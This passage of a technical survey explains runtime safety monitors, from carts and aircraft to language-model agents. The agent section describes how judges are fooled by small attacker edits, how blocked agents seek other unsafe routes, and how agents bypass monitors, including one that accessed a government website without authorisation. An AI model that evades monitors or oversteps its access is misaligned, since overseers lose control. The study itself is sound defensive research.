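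The table shows how well each method predicted safety. The first number in each cell is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one. Guessing would score 50%. The second number measures overconfidence. The researchers grouped the reports into ten confidence bands and took the worst band, where they subtracted the actual percentage of safe cases from the confidence. A negative number means the method was too cautious in every band.

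| Method | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 70%, 46 | 80%, 32 |
| ModelGuard alone | 67%, 44 | 66%, 32 |
| Product | 78%, 18 | 82%, 18 |
| Weighted average | 74%, 47 | 81%, 42 |
| Logistic regression (learned) | 76%, −2 | 83%, 14 |
| Bayesian estimate (learned) | 76%, 57 | 92%, 22 |

All the combined estimates were better than either monitor alone at telling safe cases from unsafe ones, though the weighted average was only slightly better for the underwater vehicle. But the product could still overstate confidence by 18 points, which is a serious error for a system that must rarely fail.

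The researchers tried to correct the overconfidence by penalising it more heavily during calibration. This worked for the underwater vehicle, where the product became underconfident in every band. For the car, the product's overconfidence hardly changed, because ModelGuard's confidence values became more conservative on average but less conservative above 90%. The researchers suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning and not as the final decision on safety.

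Their theorem also gives only a weak guarantee. If the two monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂ and the product is x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

> (x − e₁)(x − e₂)

With errors of 2 percentage points, a reported confidence of 95% guarantees only 86%. For the car, the measured errors were about 16 and 32 points, so a report of 95% would guarantee only about 50%. The theorem covers two monitors and requires several independence assumptions.

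### When failures are not independent

How much independence matters depends on what the probabilities are used for. The table compares independent failures, failures that always occur together and mutually exclusive failures.

| Calculation | Independent | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assumptions hold with 95% probability each. Chance that both hold | 90.25% | 95% | 90% |
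| The same with ten assumptions. Chance that all hold | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| Two redundant sensors fail with 5% probability each. Chance that both fail | 0.25% | 5% | 0% |

If all the assumptions have to hold, engineers lose little by not treating their failures as independent. For two assumptions that each hold with 95% probability, adding the failure probabilities, as in the risk sum, gives a lower bound of 90% instead of 90.25%. The difference is larger with ten assumptions, but the bound is valid however the failures are related.

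The failure probabilities of redundant sensors can be multiplied only if the sensors fail independently. If the cart is safe as long as one of two sensors works, and each fails 5% of the time, multiplying gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. If fog blinds both at once, that chance is 5%, twenty times higher.

*Confidence Composition* treats its assumptions as independent and calls this cautious unless their failures share a cause. That is correct for redundant sensors. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities too cautious. If each is 95% likely to hold, the product is 90.25%, while a shared cause raises the true probability towards 95%. The researchers report that independence was approximately true in their two tests, but a shared cause can also make the monitors themselves inaccurate. Murky water might make the vehicle's sonar unreliable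 and also spoil the readings a monitor uses to estimate the sonar's accuracy, and neither adding nor multiplying probabilities would correct that estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to safety arguments in which a claim is reopened when its confidence score falls below a threshold, such as the 0.95 that Abeywickrama and colleagues use as an example. If an argument needs ten claims, each with confidence just above 0.95, the confidence in all ten could be as low as 0.5 before any claim is reopened.

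### Deadlines for recovery

A monitor can also use a statistical bound and a proof together to determine when to take control away from a learned controller. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller adapts to faults during flight, such as an actuator that starts to push in the wrong direction. The controller recovered from 97.8% of such faults within its training range, but it needs time to adapt. A shield that switches to a safe mode at the first sign of trouble and stays there can stop the controller before it recovers.

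Shojaei uses conformal prediction to set a recovery deadline, so that the shield allows time for adaptation before it steps in. This kept the controller in charge 94.5% of the time, while the shield still caught failures to recover.

Engineers can set a deadline from data. Suppose they simulate 19 faults and the slowest recovery takes 40 seconds. If the next fault is exchangeable with these, the controller has at least a 95% chance of recovering within 40 seconds, so a shield that waits that long interrupts few successful recoveries. If the controller never recovers from a fault, the recovery time counts as infinite. When it fails to recover from 22 of 1,000 simulated faults, engineers can set a finite deadline for 95% of faults but not for 98%.

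The deadline limits how often the shield interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded. It does not show that the spacecraft can survive the wait, so the design also needs a hard limit that applies before the deadline. Shojaei's shield enforces nine formal rules, and the Kind 2 model checker verified that the shield's predictor is sound.

The hard limit has to take effect while the state is still recoverable. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* calls it a common error to confuse safe states with recoverable ones. The paper also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the primary controller, since it may have to undo what that controller did. The cart meets this requirement because it can brake at 4 m/s² but accelerate at only 2 m/s².

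Suppose the cart's learned controller needs up to two seconds to adapt after a wheel slips, and the cart coasts at 10 m/s in the meantime. The stopping formula gives a stopping distance of 12.5 m at that speed. If the wheel slips 40 m from the obstacle, the cart is still 20 m away when the two-second deadline expires, and the fallback can take over safely. If it slips 30 m away, the fallback has to take over after 1.7 seconds, when the cart is 13 m from the obstacle, because waiting for the deadline would leave only 10 m.

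In this design, a wrong deadline reduces performance but not safety, as long as the hard limit is correct. This matters because the deadline is least reliable for unfamiliar faults. A retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered from only 57–67% of faults outside its training range. Training on four times as much data from inside that range made the results worse, while training on a wider range of faults improved them.

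Engineers can sometimes prove the recovery time instead. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies a region around a trusted recovery movement where any deviation shrinks exponentially, and its monitor hands over control at a certified time. For example, if the deviation halves every second, a robot that starts 1 m off course is within about 6 cm after four seconds. This calculation needs no recorded recoveries or assumptions about the primary controller, but it needs an accurate model of the robot during recovery.

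## Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities have to decide whether a particular aircraft may fly, so aviation shows what evidence institutions accept about a monitor in practice. The main standard relies on how carefully engineers specified, built and tested the monitor and the fallback. It does not require a formal proof or a statistical bound for the whole system.

### The ASTM standard

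Before an aircraft enters service, engineers traditionally have to show that each piece of its software and hardware meets its documented requirements. They usually can't do this for a neural network, or for purchased software whose source code is unavailable. The standards body ASTM International offers an alternative in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269). The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft, but parts of it may also suit crewed ones.

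According to NASA, ASTM set up the working group to capture an architecture from NASA's research on autonomous aircraft. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and the second in 2021, and still listed the second as active in March 2026.

The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function" and requires four parts around it:

- The input manager checks data before the other parts use it. For example, it rejects a compass heading of 5,000 degrees. It also compares measurements with known patterns of behaviour, much as the cart's monitor can detect a frozen distance sensor with the help of the speedometer.
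- The safety monitor continuously evaluates the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and selects who is in control. If several monitors disagree, an arbitrator has to choose between their recommendations.
- The switch obeys only the safety monitor and passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- One or more recovery functions, the standard's name for fallback controllers, keep the aircraft within its safe limits. They may use only checked data, and their commands must be available the moment the monitor selects them.

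Designers must set an outer limit that the aircraft may never cross and an inner threshold at which the recovery function takes over. For the cart at 10 m/s, the outer limit is the obstacle and the threshold for full acceleration is 14.0 m. They must also account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

The aircraft may rely on this protection only in conditions that the monitors and the recovery functions both cover:

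> covered conditions = (covered by at least one monitor) ∩ (covered by at least one recovery function)

Suppose a drone can recover by landing immediately, which is safe over fields, or by returning to base, which requires satellite navigation. Over a lake without satellite navigation, neither works, so the drone must not fly there even if its monitor works perfectly.

Taken literally, the formula could count a condition as covered even if the only monitor detects a low battery and the only recovery function avoids other aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a stricter requirement, that a monitor be able to trigger a suitable recovery function, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper co-written by the working group's chair about the standard's second edition.

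ASTM only recommends an acceptable false alarm rate and leaves the number to the designers. A monitor that intervenes far too often could therefore still comply, just as the inductive safety proof would hold for a monitor that rejects every action.

### How well engineers must assure the monitor

Under the standard, a safety assessment of the aircraft determines the required quality of each part, which engineers express as a design assurance level. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and lower levels require less evidence. A level mainly prescribes how engineers develop and verify a component. It isn't a measured failure rate, and the earlier calculation showed why nobody could measure a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour before deployment.

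In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, NASA researchers Neogi, Young and Dill require engineers to assure both the runtime monitor and the recovery action to the level that the monitored function needs. They also require a higher level of assurance for the monitor than for the system it monitors.

These two requirements are compatible because the level a function needs can differ from the level its software has reached. If a neural network steers an aircraft and a steering error could be catastrophic, the steering function needs level A. Nobody can assure the network to that level, so the monitor and the fallback must reach it instead. Nagarajan and colleagues give the same example of a level A function that needs level A protection.

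The rule is hard to satisfy if the monitor uses machine learning. Neogi and colleagues want engineers to assure monitors by conventional means, which include tracing the software to its requirements and checking that the tests exercise all of its code. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that engineers cannot trace a learned component's code to design intent. A single test image may run every line of a network's code, so engineers learn little from full code coverage about how the network responds to other images.

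A second monitor could check the learned one, but the guarantee would then depend on the second monitor. If that one is also learned, the same problem remains.

Engineers can avoid this problem by letting a learned detector trigger extra interventions but never cancel one from a conventional monitor. If the fallback is safe whenever it takes over, the detector's mistakes can cause needless stops but no accidents. This works only if the conventional monitor can detect every relevant hazard on its own. It may be able to check an aircraft's position on a runway, but recognising a person in a camera image is much harder without machine learning. Cofer therefore asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network.

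Neogi and colleagues describe a small drone on which NASA tested automatic interventions. One component, Safeguard, predicts when the drone is about to violate a constraint such as a no-fly zone. After an early warning, the drone hovers until its operator decides what to do, but after an urgent alert it lands immediately.

The team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases and selected 472 relevant failure cases, of which 92 were unique. It ran all 92 using flight logs and a simulator, corrected the design errors they exposed, and ran them all again, with independent verification of the results. This tested known failure cases thoroughly, but it does not give a failure probability, because the 92 cases were not a random sample of future flights.

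The drone also shows how demanding the rule is. It hovers and lands using a commercial autopilot that was not developed to the standards NASA used for the rest of the onboard software. Another component checks that the autopilot can enter the requested mode, but to meet the rule, engineers would still need evidence that the autopilot then lands the drone safely.

### The taxiing demonstration

A research project led by Collins Aerospace applied the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard to aircraft taxiing, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and this estimate guided the steering. The monitoring system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

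Three monitors estimated the same distance without machine learning. A fourth checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to reset the GPS position |
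| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations over time | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Compares the network's inputs with its training data | To help the aircraft resume after a slowdown or stop |

The inertial monitor is the last choice because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in its sideways acceleration reading causes a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which is 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. A GPS velocity error of 0.05 m/s causes a slower drift of 3 m after a minute. The vision monitor can remove this error because it detects the centreline directly.

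The system continually selected the estimate with the highest confidence and chose between normal speed, slowing down and stopping. It considered the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft did not have to stop for every brief error.

The team wrote formal specifications for two components, one that selects a monitor and one that decides whether to slow down or stop. Software then generated both components from the specifications, together with proofs that they were correct. The proofs did not cover the accuracy of the position estimates. If the GPS monitor reported a wrong position with high confidence, the selector could follow its specification and still choose the wrong estimate.

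To simulate a defect, the researchers trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. According to Cofer, the monitoring system intervened to maintain safety in both cases. In the noon test, it slowed or stopped the aircraft based on its predicted distance from the centreline.

Cofer does not report the number of runs, the success rate or the number of needless stops. The demonstration shows that the architecture can handle a badly trained network, but not how reliably it does so. The fault tested also left the GPS monitor unaffected. Glare might be harder to handle when GPS is unavailable, because it could mislead both the neural network and the vision monitor.

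### Ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force already uses such a monitor in its F-16 fighters. The automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control from the pilot shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground. The unverified primary controller in this case is the pilot, who is licensed but can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

ASTM uses a generic version of this system to illustrate its standard. The monitor receives the aircraft's position, speed, bank angle and direction of travel, along with a digital map of the terrain. It predicts the paths of one or more escape manoeuvres and compares them with the map. When an impact is imminent, an autopilot flies the selected manoeuvre. The pilot regains control once the aircraft has cleared the terrain by a sufficient margin.

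As with the cart, the main difficulty is timing. Pilots find early interventions a nuisance because they interfere with the mission, but late ones might not prevent a crash.

A simplified example shows how little room there is. A jet dives at 200 m/s towards flat ground at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 m of height per second. The autopilot needs one second to level the wings. It then pulls the jet out of the dive with an acceleration of 40 m/s² across its path, about four times the acceleration of gravity. The jet follows an arc with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 m and, before it flies level, loses another

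> 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 m

The system must therefore intervene at a height of at least 234 m. If the terrain map could be wrong by 30 m, the minimum rises to 264 m. The system would then intervene needlessly when a pilot intended to pull out at 250 m.

A harder manoeuvre allows the system to wait longer. At 20 m/s² instead of 40 m/s², the arc would be twice as large and the jet would need 368 m instead of 234 m. But if a heavily loaded jet achieves only 30 m/s² when the monitor's calculation assumes 40 m/s², it loses 45 m more altitude than predicted and could hit the ground, just as the cart hits the obstacle on the wet floor. The jet could also hit a new mast that is missing from the map.

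The system's use on the F-16 shows that an air force accepted this trade-off, but it does not establish a failure rate. To estimate one, engineers would have to count both the crashes the system prevented and those that happened despite it. To judge its permissiveness, they would also have to count needless interventions.

### Where regulators stand in 2026

US and European regulators are still deciding what evidence they will accept for machine learning in aircraft, so how much a monitor can contribute is not settled. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that both are developing guidance emphasising model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring.

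A software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed an example to the second edition of F3269. In the example, a conventional monitor limits an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. The human pilot is the last fallback and can take over if the automatic fallback is not enough. In ground collision avoidance, by contrast, the pilot is the component that needs monitoring.

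FAA participation does not imply approval. According to Cofer, a goal of the standard was for the FAA to accept its monitors as sufficient for updating the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. The 2021 edition states only that it will minimise changes to an existing certification. Neogi and colleagues note that traditional certification does not usually give credit for runtime assurance.

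EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA and Boeing among the members of the group that helped develop the proposal. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, including those based on supervised and unsupervised learning.

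According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published the proposal in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its separate concept paper to cover reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. Runtime monitors are especially important in these operations because no one is there to correct a mistake.

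CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA official who said that early in 2026 the agency might certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft, supported by continuous safety assessment in service. This assessment can show that a system performs worse than expected, but unlike a runtime monitor, it does not necessarily stop a dangerous action.

A monitor can also support a narrower claim. For some drones, European rules scale the requirements to the risk of each operation. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German feasibility study on cargo drones that fly over unpopulated areas. If a drone leaves its permitted area, a monitor ends the flight so that the drone cannot reach a populated area.

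The claim is easier to support because it does not require the drone to complete its flight safely. Suppose a drone flies at 50 m/s at a height of 150 m, its monitor takes up to half a second to react, and ending the flight means letting the drone fall. Without air resistance or wind, the drone travels up to 25 m before the monitor reacts and another 277 m during its 5.5-second fall. An empty strip about 300 m wide around the permitted area would therefore protect people beyond the strip, even though the drone would be destroyed.

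## Monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out by calling other software, such as an email service or a payment system. Engineers can put a monitor between the model and that software to check every call before it takes effect. The language model is then the primary controller, and its calls correspond to the cart's acceleration commands.

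Shawn Ray examines in *What Can Be Enforced?* which guarantees such a monitor can give. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments for a user under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it must not send anything.

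A monitor can check the second and third rules exactly. The first rule depends on whether an email contains personal data, which only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can decide.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce exactly

The monitor enforces the spending cap by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. If the cap is £500 and the assistant has already sent someone £420 today, the monitor allows another £80 but blocks £100. The proof is the same induction as for Simplex. The total starts at zero and no allowed transfer takes it above the cap, so it stays within the cap whatever the language model proposes. The monitor only needs a trusted clock to tell when a new day begins.

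The assistant is easier to protect than the cart in one respect. A moving cart hits the obstacle if it does nothing, so it needs a fallback controller that brakes. Blocking the assistant's payment call has no outside effect, so it can't break a rule about what the assistant sends.

Ray builds on a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who showed in 2000 that monitors of running programs can enforce only safety properties. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property because a missing confirmation might still come, just as the cart might still arrive at the loading bay.

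Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that a monitor can enforce some rules of this kind if it may delay actions. It would queue each payment and release it when the confirmation arrives. But the assistant's monitor has to allow or block each call immediately. If it allows a payment and no confirmation follows, the money has already been sent, but blocking the payment interferes with an assistant that would have confirmed it.

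Ray proves that a monitor in this position can enforce a rule without disturbing compliant behaviour if and only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can work out from past actions whether the next one would break it. Allowing the monitor to replace actions instead of blocking them does not make any more rules enforceable. Engineers can sometimes rewrite a rule to meet these conditions, for example by requiring a confirmation before each payment.

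Engineers may also want to check a set of rules before using it, for instance to find a rule that could never block anything because of a mistake in its condition. Ray proves that no program can detect such rules in every case if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. The check becomes possible if the counters only go up, the rules compare them only with fixed limits, and a few other restrictions hold. Daily caps and bans after revocation fit this pattern, but a cap that subtracts refunds doesn't, because its counter can go down. A monitor can still enforce that cap, but Ray's result doesn't guarantee that software can analyse it in advance.

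### No way around the monitor

The proof for the spending cap assumes that a blocked payment really does not happen. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, lists four conditions that together ensure this:

- Every effect passes through the monitor.
- The monitor handles one call at a time, so it knows exactly which effects have already occurred.
- Each call waits for the monitor's decision, and the monitor rejects every call that would break the rule.
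- A call does not go ahead if the monitor rejects it or fails to reach a decision.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant proposes two transfers of £300 to the same person at the same moment. If the monitor checks both before either has gone through, it finds a total of zero each time and allows both, so the recipient gets £600 despite the £500 cap.

The monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. If its rule is "no unapproved request ever occurs", a single unapproved request permanently violates the rule, even if the monitor blocks it. The monitor may then reject every later request, including valid ones. Resetting it after each rejection could erase the record that the user has revoked access. Ferrando recommends that the monitor check only whether the current request is permissible, given what has actually happened.

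The monitor also needs evidence from a source that the model cannot write to. For example, a language model's statement that the user has approved a payment does not show that the user approved it, so the monitor needs a separate record of the approval.

The first condition fails if engineers forget to connect even one tool to the monitor. Agents reached systems outside their test environments in 2026, and according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, a British minister said that an OpenAI agent had accessed information on a government website without authorisation. Engineers therefore have to verify the assumption that an agent cannot bypass the monitor.

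### When the monitor needs a judge

For the rule about personal data, the monitor relies on a judge that gives each email a score. Suppose the scores turn out as follows:

| Judge's score | Emails with personal data | Emails without personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 60% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% |
| High | 70% | 10% |

If the monitor blocks only high scores, it misses 30% of the emails with personal data and needlessly blocks 10% of the others. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses only 5% but needlessly blocks 40%. Suppose the designers accept a miss rate of 10%. The best the monitor can do is block all high scores and a random 80% of the medium ones, which needlessly blocks

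> 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%

of the harmless emails. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933. The monitor should first block the scores that are most typical of violations compared with harmless emails, and continue until it reaches the permitted miss rate. Ray points out that no additional software around the judge can improve on this if it uses the same information. To miss nothing at all, this monitor would have to block every email, since some emails with personal data get a low score.

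More information can help, provided the judge uses it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and the same instruction behind it, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge with seven billion parameters scored the unauthorised call as more dangerous in 97% of the pairs. A judge with three billion did so in 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

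A judge could also read the agent's written reasoning, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### A certificate that may block everything

Engineers usually don't know how a judge's scores are distributed, but they can use conformal prediction to set the threshold from recorded violations. The resulting certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that the monitor lets a violation through. The bound holds for any judge, even a useless one, because the monitor can still meet it by blocking everything.

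As with the cart's hourly limit, the certificate requires far more data if engineers calibrate it per action instead of per episode. If an episode has 20 actions and at most 5% of episodes may be unsafe, they need at least 399 recorded violations instead of 19 episodes.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges scored a random attacker's goal as more dangerous than a random user task in 66% to 86% of cases. They saw only the instructions, not complete tool calls with their context, so these results are weak evidence of how well the judges would work in a real agent.

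With a permitted miss rate of 5%, the certified threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges, solely because the calibration sample was too small. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 cases, but Ray used half of the 35 attacker goals for testing, which left only 17 or 18 for calibration. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, one of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

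The certificate also assumes that future violations resemble the recorded ones, but an attacker has an incentive to make them different. Ray calculates that if an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η (eta) per action, the risk for an episode of H actions rises by at most Hη. Engineers can compensate with a stricter threshold only if η is smaller than the per-action miss rate they planned to permit.

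In Ray's test, one small, fixed change to the text the judges read raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, an increase of that size would be far too large to compensate for. But Ray measured the increase at only one threshold, so it could be different at a calibrated threshold.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

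When a monitor blocks a call, the agent usually finds out and may try something else, like the planner that keeps proposing alternatives until the monitor allows one. Recordings of an agent running without a monitor may therefore not show how it behaves with one.

Ray demonstrates this with two imaginary assistants that each take two actions. The first action is a violation half the time, and the judge can't tell when. If the monitor allows the first action, the second is always harmless. Without a monitor, the two assistants therefore behave identically.

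Suppose the monitor must prevent every violation, so it always blocks the first action. After the block, one assistant does something harmless. The other attempts a new violation half the time, so the monitor must block its second action too. The monitor needlessly blocks an average of 0.5 actions per episode for the first assistant and 1 for the second. Recordings made without a monitor cannot reveal this difference, however many there are.

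Engineers could calculate the best monitor if they had a complete model of how the agent reacts, but nobody has such a model for a real agent. The best monitor may need a record of the whole episode. In a small model with two attempts and a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, Ray found that the penalty for blocking was 0.55 for a monitor with full memory, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

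Ray therefore also ran a real agent, a language model with seven billion parameters, 949 times with each of two monitors and 949 times without a monitor.

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The monitor with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, but it also blocked nearly four in five calls. Blocking that many calls at random would reduce attacks that need only one call to about 1%, so the judge's skill explains only part of the result. The monitor with the larger judge did little harm to the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

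Ray also compared each of 389 tasks with and without a monitor. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without a monitor, but five others succeeded only when it was present. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking some calls leads the agent into attacks it would otherwise have avoided. This is convincing only if the agent does the same thing each time it repeats a task under the same conditions. Otherwise, some attacks would succeed in only one of the two runs by chance.

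*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of agents that carry out transactions. Monitors in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A high blocking rate is therefore poor evidence that a monitored agent is safe or useful. However, these results come from a single study, and the review gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims it assesses.

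### Adding up uncertain evidence

A monitor can also go wrong by treating each uncertain judgement as a yes or no. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that tries to send a text to an outside service. The text draws on two earlier messages. According to a classifier, the first contains confidential information with 45% probability and the second with 25%. A monitor that ignores every probability below 50% lets the text through. But if the two events are independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential is 59%.

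It could be even higher, because the events may not be independent. Let p₁₂ be the probability that both messages are confidential, p₁ that only the first is, and p₂ that only the second is. The monitor has to find the largest possible value of

> p₁₂ + p₁ + p₂, given that p₁₂ + p₁ = 0.45 and p₁₂ + p₂ = 0.25

Adding the two conditions shows that this sum equals 0.70 − p₁₂. It is largest when the messages are never both confidential, so the upper bound on the risk is 70%. A monitor with a limit of 50% blocks the text.

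Assuming independence can be a much worse mistake when a leak requires two things to go wrong, such as a file containing personal data and the redaction tool failing on it. The same is true of redundant sensors.

The exact calculation has one unknown for every combination of facts, or more than a million for 20 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that it never underestimates the highest possible risk. If the result is within the limit, the true risk is too, although the monitor may block some actions that the exact calculation would allow. Engineers who know that certain errors are independent, or tend to occur together, can include that information to get a tighter bound.

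The bound is only as reliable as the probabilities engineers supply. They can use tests to get an upper limit on a tool's failure rate, much as they can for the cart. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail, which is a strong assumption for an assistant that reads emails from strangers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that, in tests with agents that use command lines and other tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods did.

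Other monitors estimate the risk that the agent will reach an unsafe state. Pro2Guard estimates it with a Markov chain, which is like an MDP but without a choice of actions, and learns the chain's probabilities from data. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, report a statistical guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, the error in these estimates stays below a chosen size. As with conformal bounds, engineers have to check the estimates again if they update the language model or if blocking changes its behaviour.

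There is still little evidence that monitors make agents safer in practice. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but the figure they highlight, a 65% reduction in unsafe actions, comes from one study of household agents. They also note that the guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

### One monitor may not be enough

Language-model agents can also control robots, and their monitors then have to account for physics as well as rules. Bensalem and colleagues use the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if someone needs it and not disturb anyone who is resting. A monitor can check whether the robot's plan follows these instructions before the robot starts. It can detect only later that one of the rooms is closed for a medical procedure, and it can check the robot's speed and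 distance from people only while the robot is moving.

The position paper therefore argues that a safe agent needs three checks, each of which relies on the one before. If engineers know the probability that each check works given that the earlier ones have worked, they can multiply the three to get the probability that all of them work. If they know only the separate probabilities, they can add the probabilities of failure to get an upper bound on the probability that any check fails, as in the risk sum of Wan and colleagues. Estimating these probabilities from an agent's recordings remains an open problem because the steps of a recording are not independent.

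Bensalem and colleagues explain that shields are hard to apply to language-model agents because engineers usually have no models of the environments where these agents work.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

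They argue that testing cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

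The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The world models range from level 0 to level 5:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions remain hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by comparing them with models made by scientists |
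| 3 | Causal models that human experts have checked completely |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The verifiers range from level 0 to level 10:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Improvised tests, then standardised ones |
| 3–5 | Randomised tests, then automated searches for failures, which at level 5 also use the system's internal states |
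| 6–7 | Searches that would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 sufficient for strong guarantees. The proof for the spending cap would count as level 10, since it takes only a few sentences. It also needs almost no world model, because the cap concerns only what the assistant does. A rule such as "never send an email that harms anyone" concerns what happens after the email is sent, so the verifier would need a model of the people who read it.

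Someone also has to write the specification in a formal language. Language models could help, but they are not yet reliable. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof shows only that the system satisfies the mistranslated specification.

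### Can anyone model the open world?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, quotes a similar objection about the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers had guarantees that the lander's software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not cause a failure.

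Defenders of formal guarantees concede that every guarantee is about a model, but argue that a model can be true without being exact, as with the cart's one-sided limit on braking. They add that a runtime monitor can switch to a more cautious controller if reality departs from the model.

This reply is sound for the cart but less helpful for people's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could cover a range of possible human reactions instead of predicting one. The wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the model includes the possibility that a recipient might misuse any information, the verifier can approve almost no emails. A monitor that detects the mistake afterwards does not help much either, because nobody can take back an email that someone has read.

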